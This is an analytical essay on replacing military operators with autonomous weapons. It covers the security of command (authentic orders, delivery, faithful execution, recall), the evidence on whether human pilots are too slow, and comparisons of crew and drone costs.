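# Replacing military operators with autonomous control, and the security of command

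## Operators, autonomy and what secure command requires

Military autonomy is the use of machines to do work that soldiers, sailors and aircrew used to do, such as steering a vehicle, finding a target or deciding when to fire. Armed forces have moved this way for decades. They put autopilots and homing missiles into crewed vehicles, then moved some of the people to ground stations, and are now giving whole stretches of a mission to software. The usual argument for going further is that people are slow, costly and easy to kill. Much of the public debate concerns ethics and the laws of war. The security of command is a narrower issue. It covers who can give these machines orders, who else might manage to, and whether anyone can call a machine back.

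### One strike, flown three ways

Suppose a commander orders an attack on an enemy air-defence radar. The radar is on a truck somewhere in a valley twenty kilometres long, and the truck may move. The order names the target, the area and the time by which the attack must end.

A jet with two people on board could fly this mission. An operator is a person who steers a vehicle or works its weapons, on board or at a distance, and the operators on board are its crew. The crew fly to the valley, look for the truck, judge whether what they see matches the order, and release the weapon. Their link (the radio, satellite or cable connection between a vehicle and those who direct it) carries words and data, such as the order, a new position for the truck, a report, or perhaps a cancellation. An intruder could jam the link, drowning the signal in noise so that nobody can receive it, and the crew would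 then miss any news, including news that the attack is off. An intruder could also spoof the link or the jet's satellite navigation, which means sending a false signal that the receiver takes for a true one. A forged voice order or a false navigation signal might send the jet to the wrong valley. But the intruder would have to fool two people who can look outside, check a map and habitually ask for confirmation, because radio messages cannot move the jet's controls.

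Under remote control, an operator in a ground station steers the vehicle over a link. The operator makes the same decisions as one on board would, as far as the video allows. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes drones, ground robots and uncrewed boats as depending on a continuous link for flying, navigating, identifying targets and firing. If the link is cut, most of them crash or drift off course, though larger aircraft often store a routine for this, such as circling or flying home. Because steering commands also travel by radio, an intruder who can forge them may be able to hijack the aircraft, controlling what it does rather than merely stopping it.

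The aircraft can also fly without an operator. A machine controller, the software and computer that do an operator's work, receives the order before take-off as data specifying what the radar looks like to the sensors, the edges of the valley and the deadline. Autonomy means that the machine carries out a function without further human input. Some functions can be autonomous while others are not, so even the crewed jet has some autonomy in its autopilot. Here, autonomy covers everything from take-off to impact. The link may carry a few reports and the chance to cancel, or nothing. Jamming does much less to stop such an attack. An intruder's best opportunities now come before launch, through the software, its updates and the target data, though a decoy or a false navigation signal can still mislead the sensors in flight. If a thousand aircraft run the same software, any defect in it is a shared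 flaw, present in all of them. If the aircraft form a swarm, a group of vehicles that divide tasks among themselves by exchanging messages, an intruder can also jam or forge those messages.

| | Crewed jet | Remotely piloted aircraft | Autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the target | The crew, within the order | A distant operator, within the order | The machine controller, within limits that people loaded before launch |
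| What the link carries in flight | Orders, updates, reports, cancellation | All of that, plus video, steering and weapon release | Reports and cancellation, or nothing |
| If the link fails | The crew carry on or turn back | The aircraft crashes, drifts or follows a stored routine | The attack goes on, unless the program ends it |
| Where an intruder could interfere | Messages, navigation signals, the crew's trust | The link, the ground station, navigation signals | Software, updates and target data before launch; sensors and navigation signals in flight |

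Autonomous weapons have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, could detect, attack and destroy radar emitters by itself from the early 1990s, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article on Just Security, a website about law and national security.

Specialists often classify weapons by the human's place in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking targets. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person chose. With a human on the loop, it chooses and attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody is ready to intervene. The crewed jet and the remotely piloted aircraft both have a human in the loop, because a person makes the decision in each case, however far away that person is. The autonomous aircraft has a human on the loop while its link works and out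 of the loop once the link fails, so an enemy jammer can change its category in mid-flight.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". The 2012 version, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, said "a human operator". Dropping "human" changed little, since the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

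The words "once activated" mean that somebody switches the weapon on, so a person starts the attack even when the weapon then operates with a human out of the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the targets or "specific target groups" that an operator selected. A homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen ship is semi-autonomous, however advanced its guidance. People commonly place operator-supervised weapons, whose operators can intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The directive, however, classes them as a subset of autonomous weapons, so a reader cannot tell from the word "autonomous" alone whether anyone can step in.

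American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. Weapons must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Several classes are exempt, including supervised systems that protect bases and crewed ships from sudden or massed attack, provided they target objects and not people.

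The Congressional Research Service notes that there is no agreed international definition of autonomous weapons, and governments are in no hurry to settle the rules. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reported in November that a conference of more than 120 countries in Geneva had ended without binding limits, with two more years of talks to follow.

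In the United States, the argument over the definition became pressing when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. CSIS analysts want the new text to cover more systems. They point out that the 2023 definition depends on what a system can do without a person, regardless of what the system is made of. Yet officials read it with a drone or a missile in mind. Meanwhile, the software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs many drones at once is getting close to selecting and engaging targets as the definition describes. The analysts would therefore apply the definition to any agent that can do this, whether in a munition or in a command program, and would extend the directive to every agent inside the military whose actions can lead to a kill.

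Just Security proposes a smaller change, which is to keep the existing terms but tighten them, beginning with "specific target group". The directive gives examples, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but no rule for how tightly bound a group must be. A brigade might send a drone swarm against such a formation twenty minutes after a reconnaissance aircraft saw it, and the tanks might scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one. If they may, it is hard to say that an operator selected what they hit, and even harder to say who is responsible for a mistake.

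Autonomy is also hard to define because a weapon may be able to do more by itself than its operators allow. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as able to fly the whole mission cycle by itself with an operator on the loop, supervising it. In practice an operator must approve each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security. The aircraft is designed to be autonomous, but this procedure makes it semi-autonomous. That is a concern for the security of command, because if only a setting or a procedure keeps a weapon semi-autonomous, an intruder who can change the setting can make it autonomous.

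The two camps are closer than their titles suggest, since Just Security also expects autonomy to spread from single weapons to networks of connected systems, and wants the update to address that. The objection to the CSIS wording is that it is too broad. "Any agent whose actions can lead to a kill" might include a program that only sorts reconnaissance photographs, and requiring two rounds of senior approval for every such program would either overwhelm the reviewers or turn review into a formality. CSIS seems right, though, about what an attacker would most like to reach, because corrupting the program that assigns targets gives control of every drone that obeys it, rather than just one. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* takes a third position, that no definition will be enough and that builders should hardcode human control. Engineers would then need to know what that control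 has to achieve.

### Always and never

Command and control consists of the people, rules and communications through which lawful orders reach forces and reports come back. The people form a chain of command, which the White House memorandum defines as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority to accomplish a lawful objective. Machines enter at the bottom of that chain, replacing the person who until now received the order.

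The problem of keeping weapons under control is older than autonomy, and scholars of nuclear command have studied it most intensively. The political scientist Peter Feaver framed it as what is now called the always/never standard. Weapons must always work when someone with proper authority orders their use, and must never work otherwise, whether because of an accident, theft, a forged order or an officer who decides on his own to start a war.

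Coded locks on warheads help ensure that nuclear weapons are never used without authorization. American engineers built devices called permissive action links, which prevent a warhead from arming until somebody enters a code held by higher command. A thief or a mutinous guard may then have a warhead but be unable to use it. The locks also make it harder to ensure that the weapons can always be used when ordered, because the code has to reach the unit in the middle of a war, possibly after an enemy has destroyed the headquarters that keeps it. For most of the cold war, American missile submarines did without such locks because a submerged boat is hard to reach by radio. The navy relied instead on procedures that needed several officers to act together.

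The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter because its leaders feared that a surprise attack would kill them before they could order retaliation. By most published accounts, they could switch it on in a crisis. It then monitored for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and checked whether its links to the high command still worked. If it detected explosions and the links were down, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could launch rockets that broadcast firing orders in flight to the surviving missiles. Accounts differ on how much of this ran without people. In every version, the system treated lost contact with the high command as part of the evidence that an order was due, although something as simple as a broken cable could also cut contact. Perimeter made retaliation more certain but added some risk of a launch that no leader had ordered. Some former Soviet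 officers have argued that it also helped prevent mistaken launches, since a leader who is sure of retaliation can wait out a doubtful alarm.

A weapon can only test for signs of authority, such as a code, a key or a familiar signal, not for authority itself. A test strict enough to stop forgeries will also stop some genuine orders.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a weapon receives orders on three separate channels that succeed or fail independently. On each channel, a genuine order gets through with probability p = 0.9, and an intruder succeeds in forging a message with probability q = 0.01.

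- If one channel is enough, the weapon obeys a genuine order with probability 1 − (1 − p)³, or 99.9%. The same formula with q in place of p gives the intruder nearly 3%.
- If all three must agree, the formula is p³. The intruder's chance drops to one in a million, but more than a quarter of genuine orders fail.
- If any two must agree, genuine orders succeed 97.2% of the time and forgeries about 0.03%.

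The same formula gives the friend's and the enemy's chances of success, so with a given set of channels, every stricter rule lowers both. The two-out-of-three rule improves on a single channel for both figures (90% for the friend and 1% for the enemy), so the conflict is only a tendency. But the improvement comes from the extra channels and depends on their failing independently, so a flaw common to all three would undo it.

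A force can tolerate an error rate in small drones that would be unthinkable for nuclear missiles. But designers face the same trade-off between preventing unintended attacks and completing the mission when they decide what an autonomous aircraft should do if it loses its link. Flying home follows the logic of the coded lock, while continuing the attack is closer to that of Perimeter. The Department of Defense's directive includes a version of this trade-off. A note to its definition of failure explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, and does not mean "never engaging targets".

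### Four requirements

Taking the standard apart shows what a secure system of command has to deliver. For a weapon to work whenever its commander properly orders it, the order has to reach the weapon and the weapon has to carry it out. For it never to work otherwise, it must ignore people without authority and must not go beyond the order it accepted. Time matters as well. An order that was proper at nine o'clock may have stopped being so by half past, because of a ceasefire or because a school bus has parked beside the truck. That gives:

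1. Orders are authentic. The machine acts only on orders from people entitled to give them.
2. Orders arrive, in time, in spite of jamming, distance and destroyed headquarters.
3. The machine does what its commander ordered, no less and no more.
4. Someone can recall the order, that is, cancel or change it after the machine has set out.

The crewed jet meets these four requirements mostly through its crew, who can question a strange message, continue without communications, recognise the school bus, and turn back. The remotely piloted aircraft keeps the operator's judgment but depends on the communications link for all four. The autonomous aircraft receives its order before take-off, over a cable in a hangar, so delivery is about as reliable as it can be. Whether the order is authentic depends on who had access to the hangar and the software. Whether the aircraft does what the commander ordered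 depends on how well the target description in its data matches the real target, such as a truck in a valley.

Recall suffers most, because it needs a link and a main reason for building the aircraft was to fight without one. The Department of Defense offers a partial substitute by requiring weapons to finish their engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or ask an operator for further input. A deadline works without a radio, so it limits how long a bad order can run, but it is set in advance and cannot take account of new information. The White House memorandum is stricter. It requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. An aircraft does not meet that requirement while it is out of contact.

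Recall also creates a risk, because an enemy who can forge a cancellation order may send a whole fleet home. A more powerful recall system is also more useful to an intruder who gains control of it. The same worry, applied to suppliers, seems to lie behind the memorandum's demand that no company or adversary be able to block, disable or secretly alter an AI system on which American forces depend.

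None of the four requirements addresses whether a genuine order is lawful. A crew can refuse a plainly criminal order, and a force that replaces its crews with autonomous control loses that check.

### The argument for replacing operators

The case for automation usually comes in fragments, a budget figure here and a battlefield anecdote there. In order, it runs like this:

1. Operators are slow. They cannot take in data or react as fast as modern combat demands.
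2. Operators are costly to train, to support and to rescue.
3. Operators are fragile. Enemies can kill or capture them, and they tire.
4. Remote control does not cure this, because links fail.
5. Rivals will automate, whatever one's own side does.

So militaries should automate.

CSIS states some form of every premise. Its analysts write that human operators cannot handle the coming volume of data or pace of decisions, and that humans on the battlefield are both extremely expensive and extremely vulnerable. They cite the loss of an American F-15E over Iran on the night of 2 April 2026, after which 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel helped rescue its crew of two. They also write that remote control reduces staffing less than one might expect, because a single small drone, flown by a pilot who watches its camera feed, can require three to six people per strike. Their claims about rivals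 are less consistent. They write that nobody has yet fielded end-to-end autonomy on board a drone, with Russia closest, but later write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The example is the V2U, a Russian attack drone that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, can find, choose and strike targets without an operator.

The premises about slowness, cost and fragility compare a person with a machine, and each may hold for some jobs but not others. A person may be far too slow to stop an incoming missile but quick enough to choose which bridge to bomb. The point about links is meant to rule out the obvious compromise of keeping the operator but moving him out of range. The point about rivals adds urgency, and it can persuade a government to replace operators even where the comparisons are doubtful.

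All five could be true without the conclusion following, because it also requires that a force without operators can keep its orders authentic, get them delivered, see them carried out as given and recall them, well enough for the gains to be worth having. CSIS comes nearest to supplying this premise. Its analysts insist that the military itself own the software that directs the drones, because a capability this important no more belongs inside a private company than the nuclear arsenal does. Ownership settles who is supposed to command the machines, but it does not stop anyone else from trying to command them.

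## Are human operators too slow?

The claim that operators are slow covers three kinds of work, each done at a different speed. Stopping an incoming missile requires a reaction within seconds. A pilot in an air battle takes seconds to minutes to make tactical decisions, such as whether to turn, shoot or run. Command judgments, such as whether to attack at all or whether a warning is genuine, can take minutes to days. People who argue that operators are slow tend to take evidence from one kind of work and apply the conclusion to all three.

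### Reaction: seconds or less

Suppose a missile flies towards a warship at 900 metres a second, a few metres above the waves. If the ship's radar is about 20 metres above the sea, the curve of the earth hides the missile until it is roughly 27 km away, and a more powerful radar would not detect it sooner. The missile then arrives in 27,000 ÷ 900 = 30 seconds.

The ship's operators cannot use all 30 seconds to decide, because the interceptors need time to reach the missile. If the interceptors also fly at 900 metres a second, each one meets the missile halfway.

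- If the ship fires 10 seconds after first sight, the missile is 18 km away and the interceptor meets it at 9 km. Should it miss, and should the ship need two seconds to notice, another interceptor can still meet the missile at 3.6 km.
- If an officer takes 10 more seconds to make sure, the interceptor meets the missile at 4.5 km. A follow-up shot would meet it about 1.35 km out, a second and a half before impact, when the wreckage may hit the ship anyway.

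Ten seconds of thought therefore removes most of the value of the follow-up shot. If six missiles arrive together and the officer needs five seconds to decide on each, the decisions take the entire half minute.

This is why armed forces gave their defences automatic modes decades ago. Engineers designed the Phalanx, a 20 mm gun for close-range defence, to search for, track and engage targets automatically, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Autonomy Question* (2014), and land-based versions at bases in Iraq had recorded more than 100 interceptions by 2010. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, dates automated air and missile defence to the 1980s at the latest. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in October 2025, he says that once people switch on the automatic mode on American warships, the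 machine can detect and shoot down threats from several directions by itself.

At this speed the machine's advantage is hard to dispute, but the arithmetic supports it better than the combat record does. Scharre says forces have not widely used the automatic modes in conflicts. The interceptions in Iraq are good evidence that the gun can hit what it aims at, but much weaker evidence that a machine will choose the right targets when many friendly aircraft are in the air.

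During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, batteries of Patriot, an American air and missile defence system, shot down a British Tornado and then an American F/A-18, killing everyone on board both aircraft. Scharre cites these shootings as examples of accidents with automated defences. By most published accounts, the system mistook the friendly aircraft for incoming missiles, and the operators, who could have stopped the engagements, had little time and little information beyond what the system displayed.

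A supervisor's veto works only if the supervisor has enough time to notice the machine's choice, check it and intervene before the machine fires. In the ship example, if the software classifies the contact after 5 seconds and has to fire by 10, the supervisor has 5 seconds. The supervisor also needs something to check the choice against. If the only evidence is the radar picture that misled the software, more time may just make the supervisor more confident in the same mistake.

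The weapon's default when time runs out also matters. If it needs a person's approval to fire, the ship may be lost, and if it fires unless a person objects, it may kill a friend. Suppose the ship carries 300 people and a friendly aircraft carries two, and let p be the probability that the contact is a missile that would kill everyone on the ship. On average, holding fire loses 300p lives and firing loses 2(1 − p). Firing therefore loses fewer lives whenever p exceeds 2/302, or about 0.7%, so a defender who thought a contact 99% likely to be friendly should still shoot.

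That reasoning may suit a lone ship under attack, but it is dangerous where nearly every contact is friendly. The coalition flew many aircraft over Iraq, while the Iraqi air force barely flew. If software mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, 20,000 flights will produce two mistakes on average, however few missiles the enemy has. Operators are too slow to pick each target, but a commander can reduce this risk by deciding in advance when the automatic mode should be on, and can spend hours on that decision.

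### Tactical decisions: the simulated dogfights

The best-known evidence that software can outfight a pilot comes from the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in 2019 and 2020. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe it from the organisers' side in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. Their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built a simulator in which software flew F-16s against each other in one-on-one fights at close range. Eight teams took part, ranging from a university research institute to Lockheed Martin, the largest American arms company.

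*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), an account of Lockheed Martin's entry, describes the rules of the fights. Each aircraft's only weapon was a gun, which did damage automatically whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree-wide cone in front of the aircraft's nose. At a distance of d feet the damage per second was (3,000 − d)/2,500, so it rose from 0 at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet. An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or it dropped below 1,000 feet. If neither aircraft had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

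Lockheed Martin's software learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions in the simulator and coming to favour those that earned a numerical reward. Its designers trained three separate styles of fighting. One sought a commanding position, one took shots aggressively and one took them conservatively. Another program chose among them ten times a second.

In the final, in August 2020, Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4. Its software then won all five fights, from neutral starting positions, against Banger, the call sign of a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course who flew with a virtual reality headset. DeMay and colleagues attribute this to quick kills, made with very accurate shooting as the aircraft met. Banger survived the early passes only in the last fight, by manoeuvring hard enough to draw it out. Pope and colleagues report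 that their runner-up software also beat a graduate of the course five times out of five, so the result does not depend on one unusually good program.

It is less clear whether the software won through faster reactions or faster tactical decisions. Two jets closing head-on at 1,200 miles an hour would cross the whole gun zone in about 1.4 seconds. The software could adjust its controls 50 times a second, or about 70 times in that interval, while a person needs about a quarter of a second just to respond to something simple. Those quick kills look more like a contest of reactions and aim than one of tactics. Pope and colleagues do have some evidence on tactics. Their program that switched between styles did at least as well against each opponent as the best single style, and often much better. This shows that switching helps, but not that it needs to happen ten times a second, and the opponents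 in those tests were other programs.

The conditions also favoured the software. It received the opponent's exact position, speed, attitude and remaining health, with no sensor noise. The headset was meant to give Banger equivalent information, but a pilot has to read a display before using what it shows. DeMay and colleagues call the perfect information unrealistic. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), the teams also had not trained their software to respect the limits that keep pilots from breaking the aircraft, or the safety rules of combat training. A pilot who has spent a career avoiding head-on collisions is at a disadvantage against a program that only loses points when it crashes.

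### Tactical decisions: real aircraft

DARPA and the US Air Force then put such software into a real jet, the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16 at the Air Force Test Pilot School in California. The first flights were in December 2022. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulator, even though the adversaries and weapons in these flights were simulated. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes this as the first such test in the air.

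These dogfights lasted two weeks. The software began with defensive flying, to build confidence that it was safe, and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Two pilots sat in the X-62A to watch the systems and switch between programs, and either they or the software could control the jet. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the pilots never had to use their safety switch during the dogfights. Over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

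Officials would not tell Defense News how often the software won. They said the purpose of the flights was to show that they could test it safely. The flights are good evidence of that, but no evidence that the software fights better than a pilot. Officials may have withheld the win rate because the software lost or, just as plausibly, because the Air Force wants to keep a capability secret.

Close combat is also a narrow part of air warfare. Two fighters that detect each other 80 km apart and close at 600 metres a second have more than two minutes before they meet. Their pilots lack reliable information more than they lack time. They have to decide what a faint contact is, whether it has seen them, and whether to fire now or get closer. Software that replaces them would have to make these decisions well from the same poor data.

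The tests have moved in this direction, though slowly at first. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) had software fly the X-62A in engagements beyond visual range as early as December 2022, but against a simulated adversary. In May 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, a paper by a military test pilot, reported that the aircraft still did not use real sensors and had not faced jamming, other contested conditions, or an uncooperative opponent.

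Tests in Sweden filled part of that gap at about the same time. In May and June 2025, a Saab Gripen E fighter made three flights with Centaur, software from the German company Helsing. Breaking Defense reported that Centaur flew manoeuvres beyond visual range by itself and signalled to the pilot when to fire. On the third flight it used sensor data to track a real Gripen D. IET's *Helsing tests AI air combat system as Gripen jet flies autonomously* notes that a pilot was on board to take back control. In November 2026, Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* reported that Saab had also flown its own simulator-trained software in beyond-visual-range scenarios. Saab described what it can build and fly but gave no score against a human pilot.

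The X-62A got live sensor data in April 2026. Over eight flights, its software used an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet 27 times, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Live data made the task harder. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that real sensor data is noisy and incomplete, and that such tests had typically used simulated data because engineers like to isolate one problem at a time. But an intercept only puts the aircraft in a position to attack, and the account comes from the company that makes the software. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the next upgrade will add a radar.

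The Air Force is also fitting ordinary F-16s with a kit that lets a pilot use a switch to hand control to software. DARPA (2026) announced in July that one of these jets was flying under software control with a pilot on board. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about whether combat software would perform and could be trusted in the confusion of modern war. Tests of combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range were still to come.

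In December 2026, *US Air Force's 650 MPH Autonomous Fighter Jet Fires Live Missiles* (Greenbaum, 2026) reported the first live missile shots from the YFQ-42, an uncrewed jet. This is an advance for the aircraft, but firing a missile is a different achievement from choosing a target. In Aerospace America, the drone analyst Caitlin Lee, the F-16 pilot Jesse Breau and the computer scientist Keeley Erhardt expected that a person would have to approve each air-to-air missile a drone released. Under such a rule, the drone may manoeuvre at machine speed but must wait for a person's approval before it fires.

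### Is speed what pilots are for?

Many pilots accept the 5–0 result but deny that it shows much about their job. Lee, Breau and Erhardt argue that software excels at "black and white problems" in a simulator, while real air combat has many grey areas. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Is technology replacing pilots?* (2021), three Air Force bomber pilots give examples. One recalls knowing that the computer would get him to the target a minute late unless he stepped in, and says that his own decisions usually led to a better result. Another says that a computer is great at diagnosing a malfunction, but probably cannot recommend what to do about it when the decision also depends on weather, remaining fuel and runway conditions.

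Pilots have an obvious interest in this conclusion, and what a computer probably could not do in 2021 is a poor guide to what it can do now. Lists of human strengths have also become outdated before. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the psychologist Paul Fitts wrote in 1951 that people were better than machines at storing data for long periods and at noticing dim lights and faint sounds. Machines have since overtaken people at both. Fitts also listed improvisation and judgment, which the magazine still considered human strengths in 2014.

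Still, the pilots' examples concern decisions that take minutes, and the software won its dogfights in seconds, so both sides can be right. The premise that operators are too slow for tactical decisions has good support in close combat, at least in a simulator. Beyond visual range, nobody has published a result showing that software beats a competent crew trying to win, let alone that it wins because it is faster.

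### Command judgment and the battlefield singularity

Scharre uses the term "battlefield singularity" for the most developed version of the claim that people cannot keep up with the pace of decisions. Combat would reach a tipping point at which it moves too fast for people to respond, and militaries would have to take them out of the loop altogether.

Scharre starts with the warship in automatic mode, where machines already control a small part of warfare because people cannot act in time. He expects that part to grow over several decades, until swarms of thousands of drones fight along an entire front and respond to each other's moves, while AI systems find new targets and missiles strike them. He compares the commanders in such a war to coaches on the sidelines. They could change the general instructions but not intervene in a particular exchange as it happened.

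Scharre presents this as a forecast, and it is about tactics. He told Rodriguez that most of the drones in Ukraine were still under remote control and did not really cooperate with each other. If the forecast comes true, commanders will lose control of the fighting because it is too fast, but that would not mean a machine would be better at deciding whether to start a war or when to end it. Scharre thinks there is probably value in keeping people in control of warfare even if AI becomes better at thinking.

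Much of the time commanders take to reach a decision is spent on preparation. Suppose that before a headquarters approves a strike, staff spend 50 minutes collecting and sorting reports and the commander spends 10 minutes weighing them. Software that did the staff's work in one minute would cut the total from 60 minutes to 11. Replacing the commander as well would save at most another 10. These numbers are invented and the proportions will vary, but wherever preparation takes most of the time, a force can gain most of the speed by automating preparation and still have a person make the decision.

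It would also be very hard to show that a machine's judgment is better at this level. Engineers can simulate a dogfight thousands of times and count the wins, but they have no comparable record of surprise attacks by a nuclear power, so they can't train a program on real cases or check its estimates. Scharre gives the example of VRYAN, a Soviet system of the 1980s that was supposed to predict an American attack from indicators such as the stocks in blood banks. Intelligence officers, whose superiors judged them by how much they reported, fed it worthless data, and a faster computer would not have fixed that.

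In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, felt that something was wrong and reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five. He did not report an attack, and he was right. The case shows how valuable a moment of doubt can be, though one success does not prove that people generally judge well in a crisis. A force that treats every delay as a defect will tend to design systems that leave no time for such doubt.

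### Escalation at machine speed

Scharre himself worries that, in the singularity, fast systems on both sides could escalate a conflict before anyone can stop them. He calls this a "flash war", after the flash crashes in which trading programs, reacting to one another within milliseconds, have sent share prices plunging. The damage comes from how the programs interact, even if each does exactly what its owner wanted.

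The danger of a fast exchange of attacks depends on how strongly each side responds as well as how quickly. Suppose, as a simple model, that each side answers every attack with one that is 10% stronger. If people control the exchange and each answer takes an hour, the violence is 10% greater after one hour. If machines answer once a minute, the last of the 60 answers in that hour is 1.1⁶⁰, or about 300, times as strong as the original attack. But if each answer is 10% weaker than the attack before it, the same speed reduces the violence to under 0.2% of its original level. Neither side can see the rule the other follows, however, and a commander who takes ten minutes to notice that the machines' exchange is escalating has already missed ten rounds.

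Stock exchanges deal with this through circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. This works because someone runs the exchange and can stop trading, but nobody has that control over a war, and as Scharre points out, there is no good way to call a timeout. He favours human control over nuclear weapons and a requirement that independent systems check an alert before anyone acts on it. Those measures might keep a flash war from turning nuclear, but they would not slow a conventional one.

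A flash war on land or at sea may be much slower than a stock market crash, because missiles take time to fly, launchers run empty, and drones have to recharge. Scharre expects the fastest adoption of AI in cyberwarfare, where these limits hardly apply. People can also escalate without computers, as European governments did by telegram in July 1914. No war has yet tested the risk of a flash war, but it is plausible, and it counts directly against the idea that a faster force is always better. To recall a machine, a commander has to notice the problem, make a decision and get a message through, and the machine may have finished the attack by then.

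Human operators are too slow for missile defence, but this claim is only partly supported for close air combat and unproven for command. Even missile defence does not require a force without operators. A warship in automatic mode still has a crew, and its officers decide when to turn that mode on. A navy would need another reason to leave the crew ashore, such as their cost or their vulnerability.

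## Do crews cost more than machine controllers?

An armed force starts paying for a crew years before a mission and may still be paying decades after it. It recruits and trains people, pays and houses them, replaces those who leave, and owes many of them pensions and medical care. The vehicle also costs more, because it has to keep them alive. A fighter needs a cockpit, oxygen and an ejection seat, and a warship needs room for its crew to sleep, eat and wash for months.

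Removing the crew also costs money. Engineers have to write and test the software, and repeat much of the testing when they change it. People on the ground plan missions, load weapons, maintain the links and study the sensor recordings. Nobody on board can tighten a loose connector, so the vehicle needs more reliable parts or built-in spares. Forces have also lost uncrewed aircraft at a considerably higher rate than crewed ones.

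### A formula for the cost of a mission

A simple formula puts these items together. The average cost of one mission is

C = R + A/N + pK

- R is the running cost of the mission, such as fuel, maintenance and the pay of everyone involved.
- A is the purchase price of the vehicle, including its share of the development cost.
- N is the average number of missions it flies before it crashes, falls to enemy fire or wears out.
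- p is the chance of losing it on any one mission.
- K is the cost of training replacements for the people who die or fall into enemy hands when it is lost. For an uncrewed vehicle, K is zero.

If a vehicle has a probability p of being lost on each mission and wears out after M missions, it will fly an average of N = (1 − (1 − p)^M)/p missions. In peacetime p is tiny and N is close to M, so the cost depends on how quickly the vehicle wears out. In heavy fighting N is close to 1/p. An aircraft with a 5% chance of loss per mission will last about 20 missions on average, even if its engine could last for thousands.

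The best-known figures for K come from RAND, an American research institute. In 2019 it compared the cost of keeping experienced Air Force pilots with the cost of training new ones. *How much does it cost to train an Air Force pilot?* (Hollings, 2023) reproduces its estimates. In 2018 dollars, training a pilot cost about $1.1 million for the C-17 transport, $5.6 million for the F-16 and $10.2 million for the F-35A.

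Adding the $10.2 million cost of training an F-35A pilot to the fleet's running costs may count some fuel and maintenance twice, because pilots learn largely by flying. The training cost is also spread over a pilot's years of service. If the pilot stays for ten years and flies 200 hours a year (both assumed figures), training costs about $5,100 per flying hour.

An air force may save more on practice than on training. Fighter pilots do much of their peacetime flying to stay proficient. Software needs no such practice, so an air force could leave many uncrewed jets in storage and save the fuel and the wear. It would still have to fly some of them to check that they work and to let mechanics and the pilots of accompanying aircraft practise. Remote control offers part of this saving, since a remote pilot can do a lot of practice in a simulator that looks much like the real ground station.

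### Global Hawk and Poseidon

The most careful published comparison is *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems*, by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares cost estimates for Congress. It compares the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large uncrewed surveillance aircraft, with the P-8 Poseidon, the US Navy's crewed patrol jet. *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft* (2021), a post on the defence procurement blog Acquisition Talk, quotes CBO's input figures. The purchase cost per hour and average life in the table below are calculated from those figures.

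| | RQ-4 (uncrewed) | P-8 (crewed) |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $239 million | $307 million |
| Running cost per flying hour | $18,700 | $29,900 |
| Purchase cost per flying hour | $16,500 | $12,400 |
| Total per flying hour | $35,200 | $42,300 |
| Average life these figures imply | 14,500 hours | 24,800 hours |

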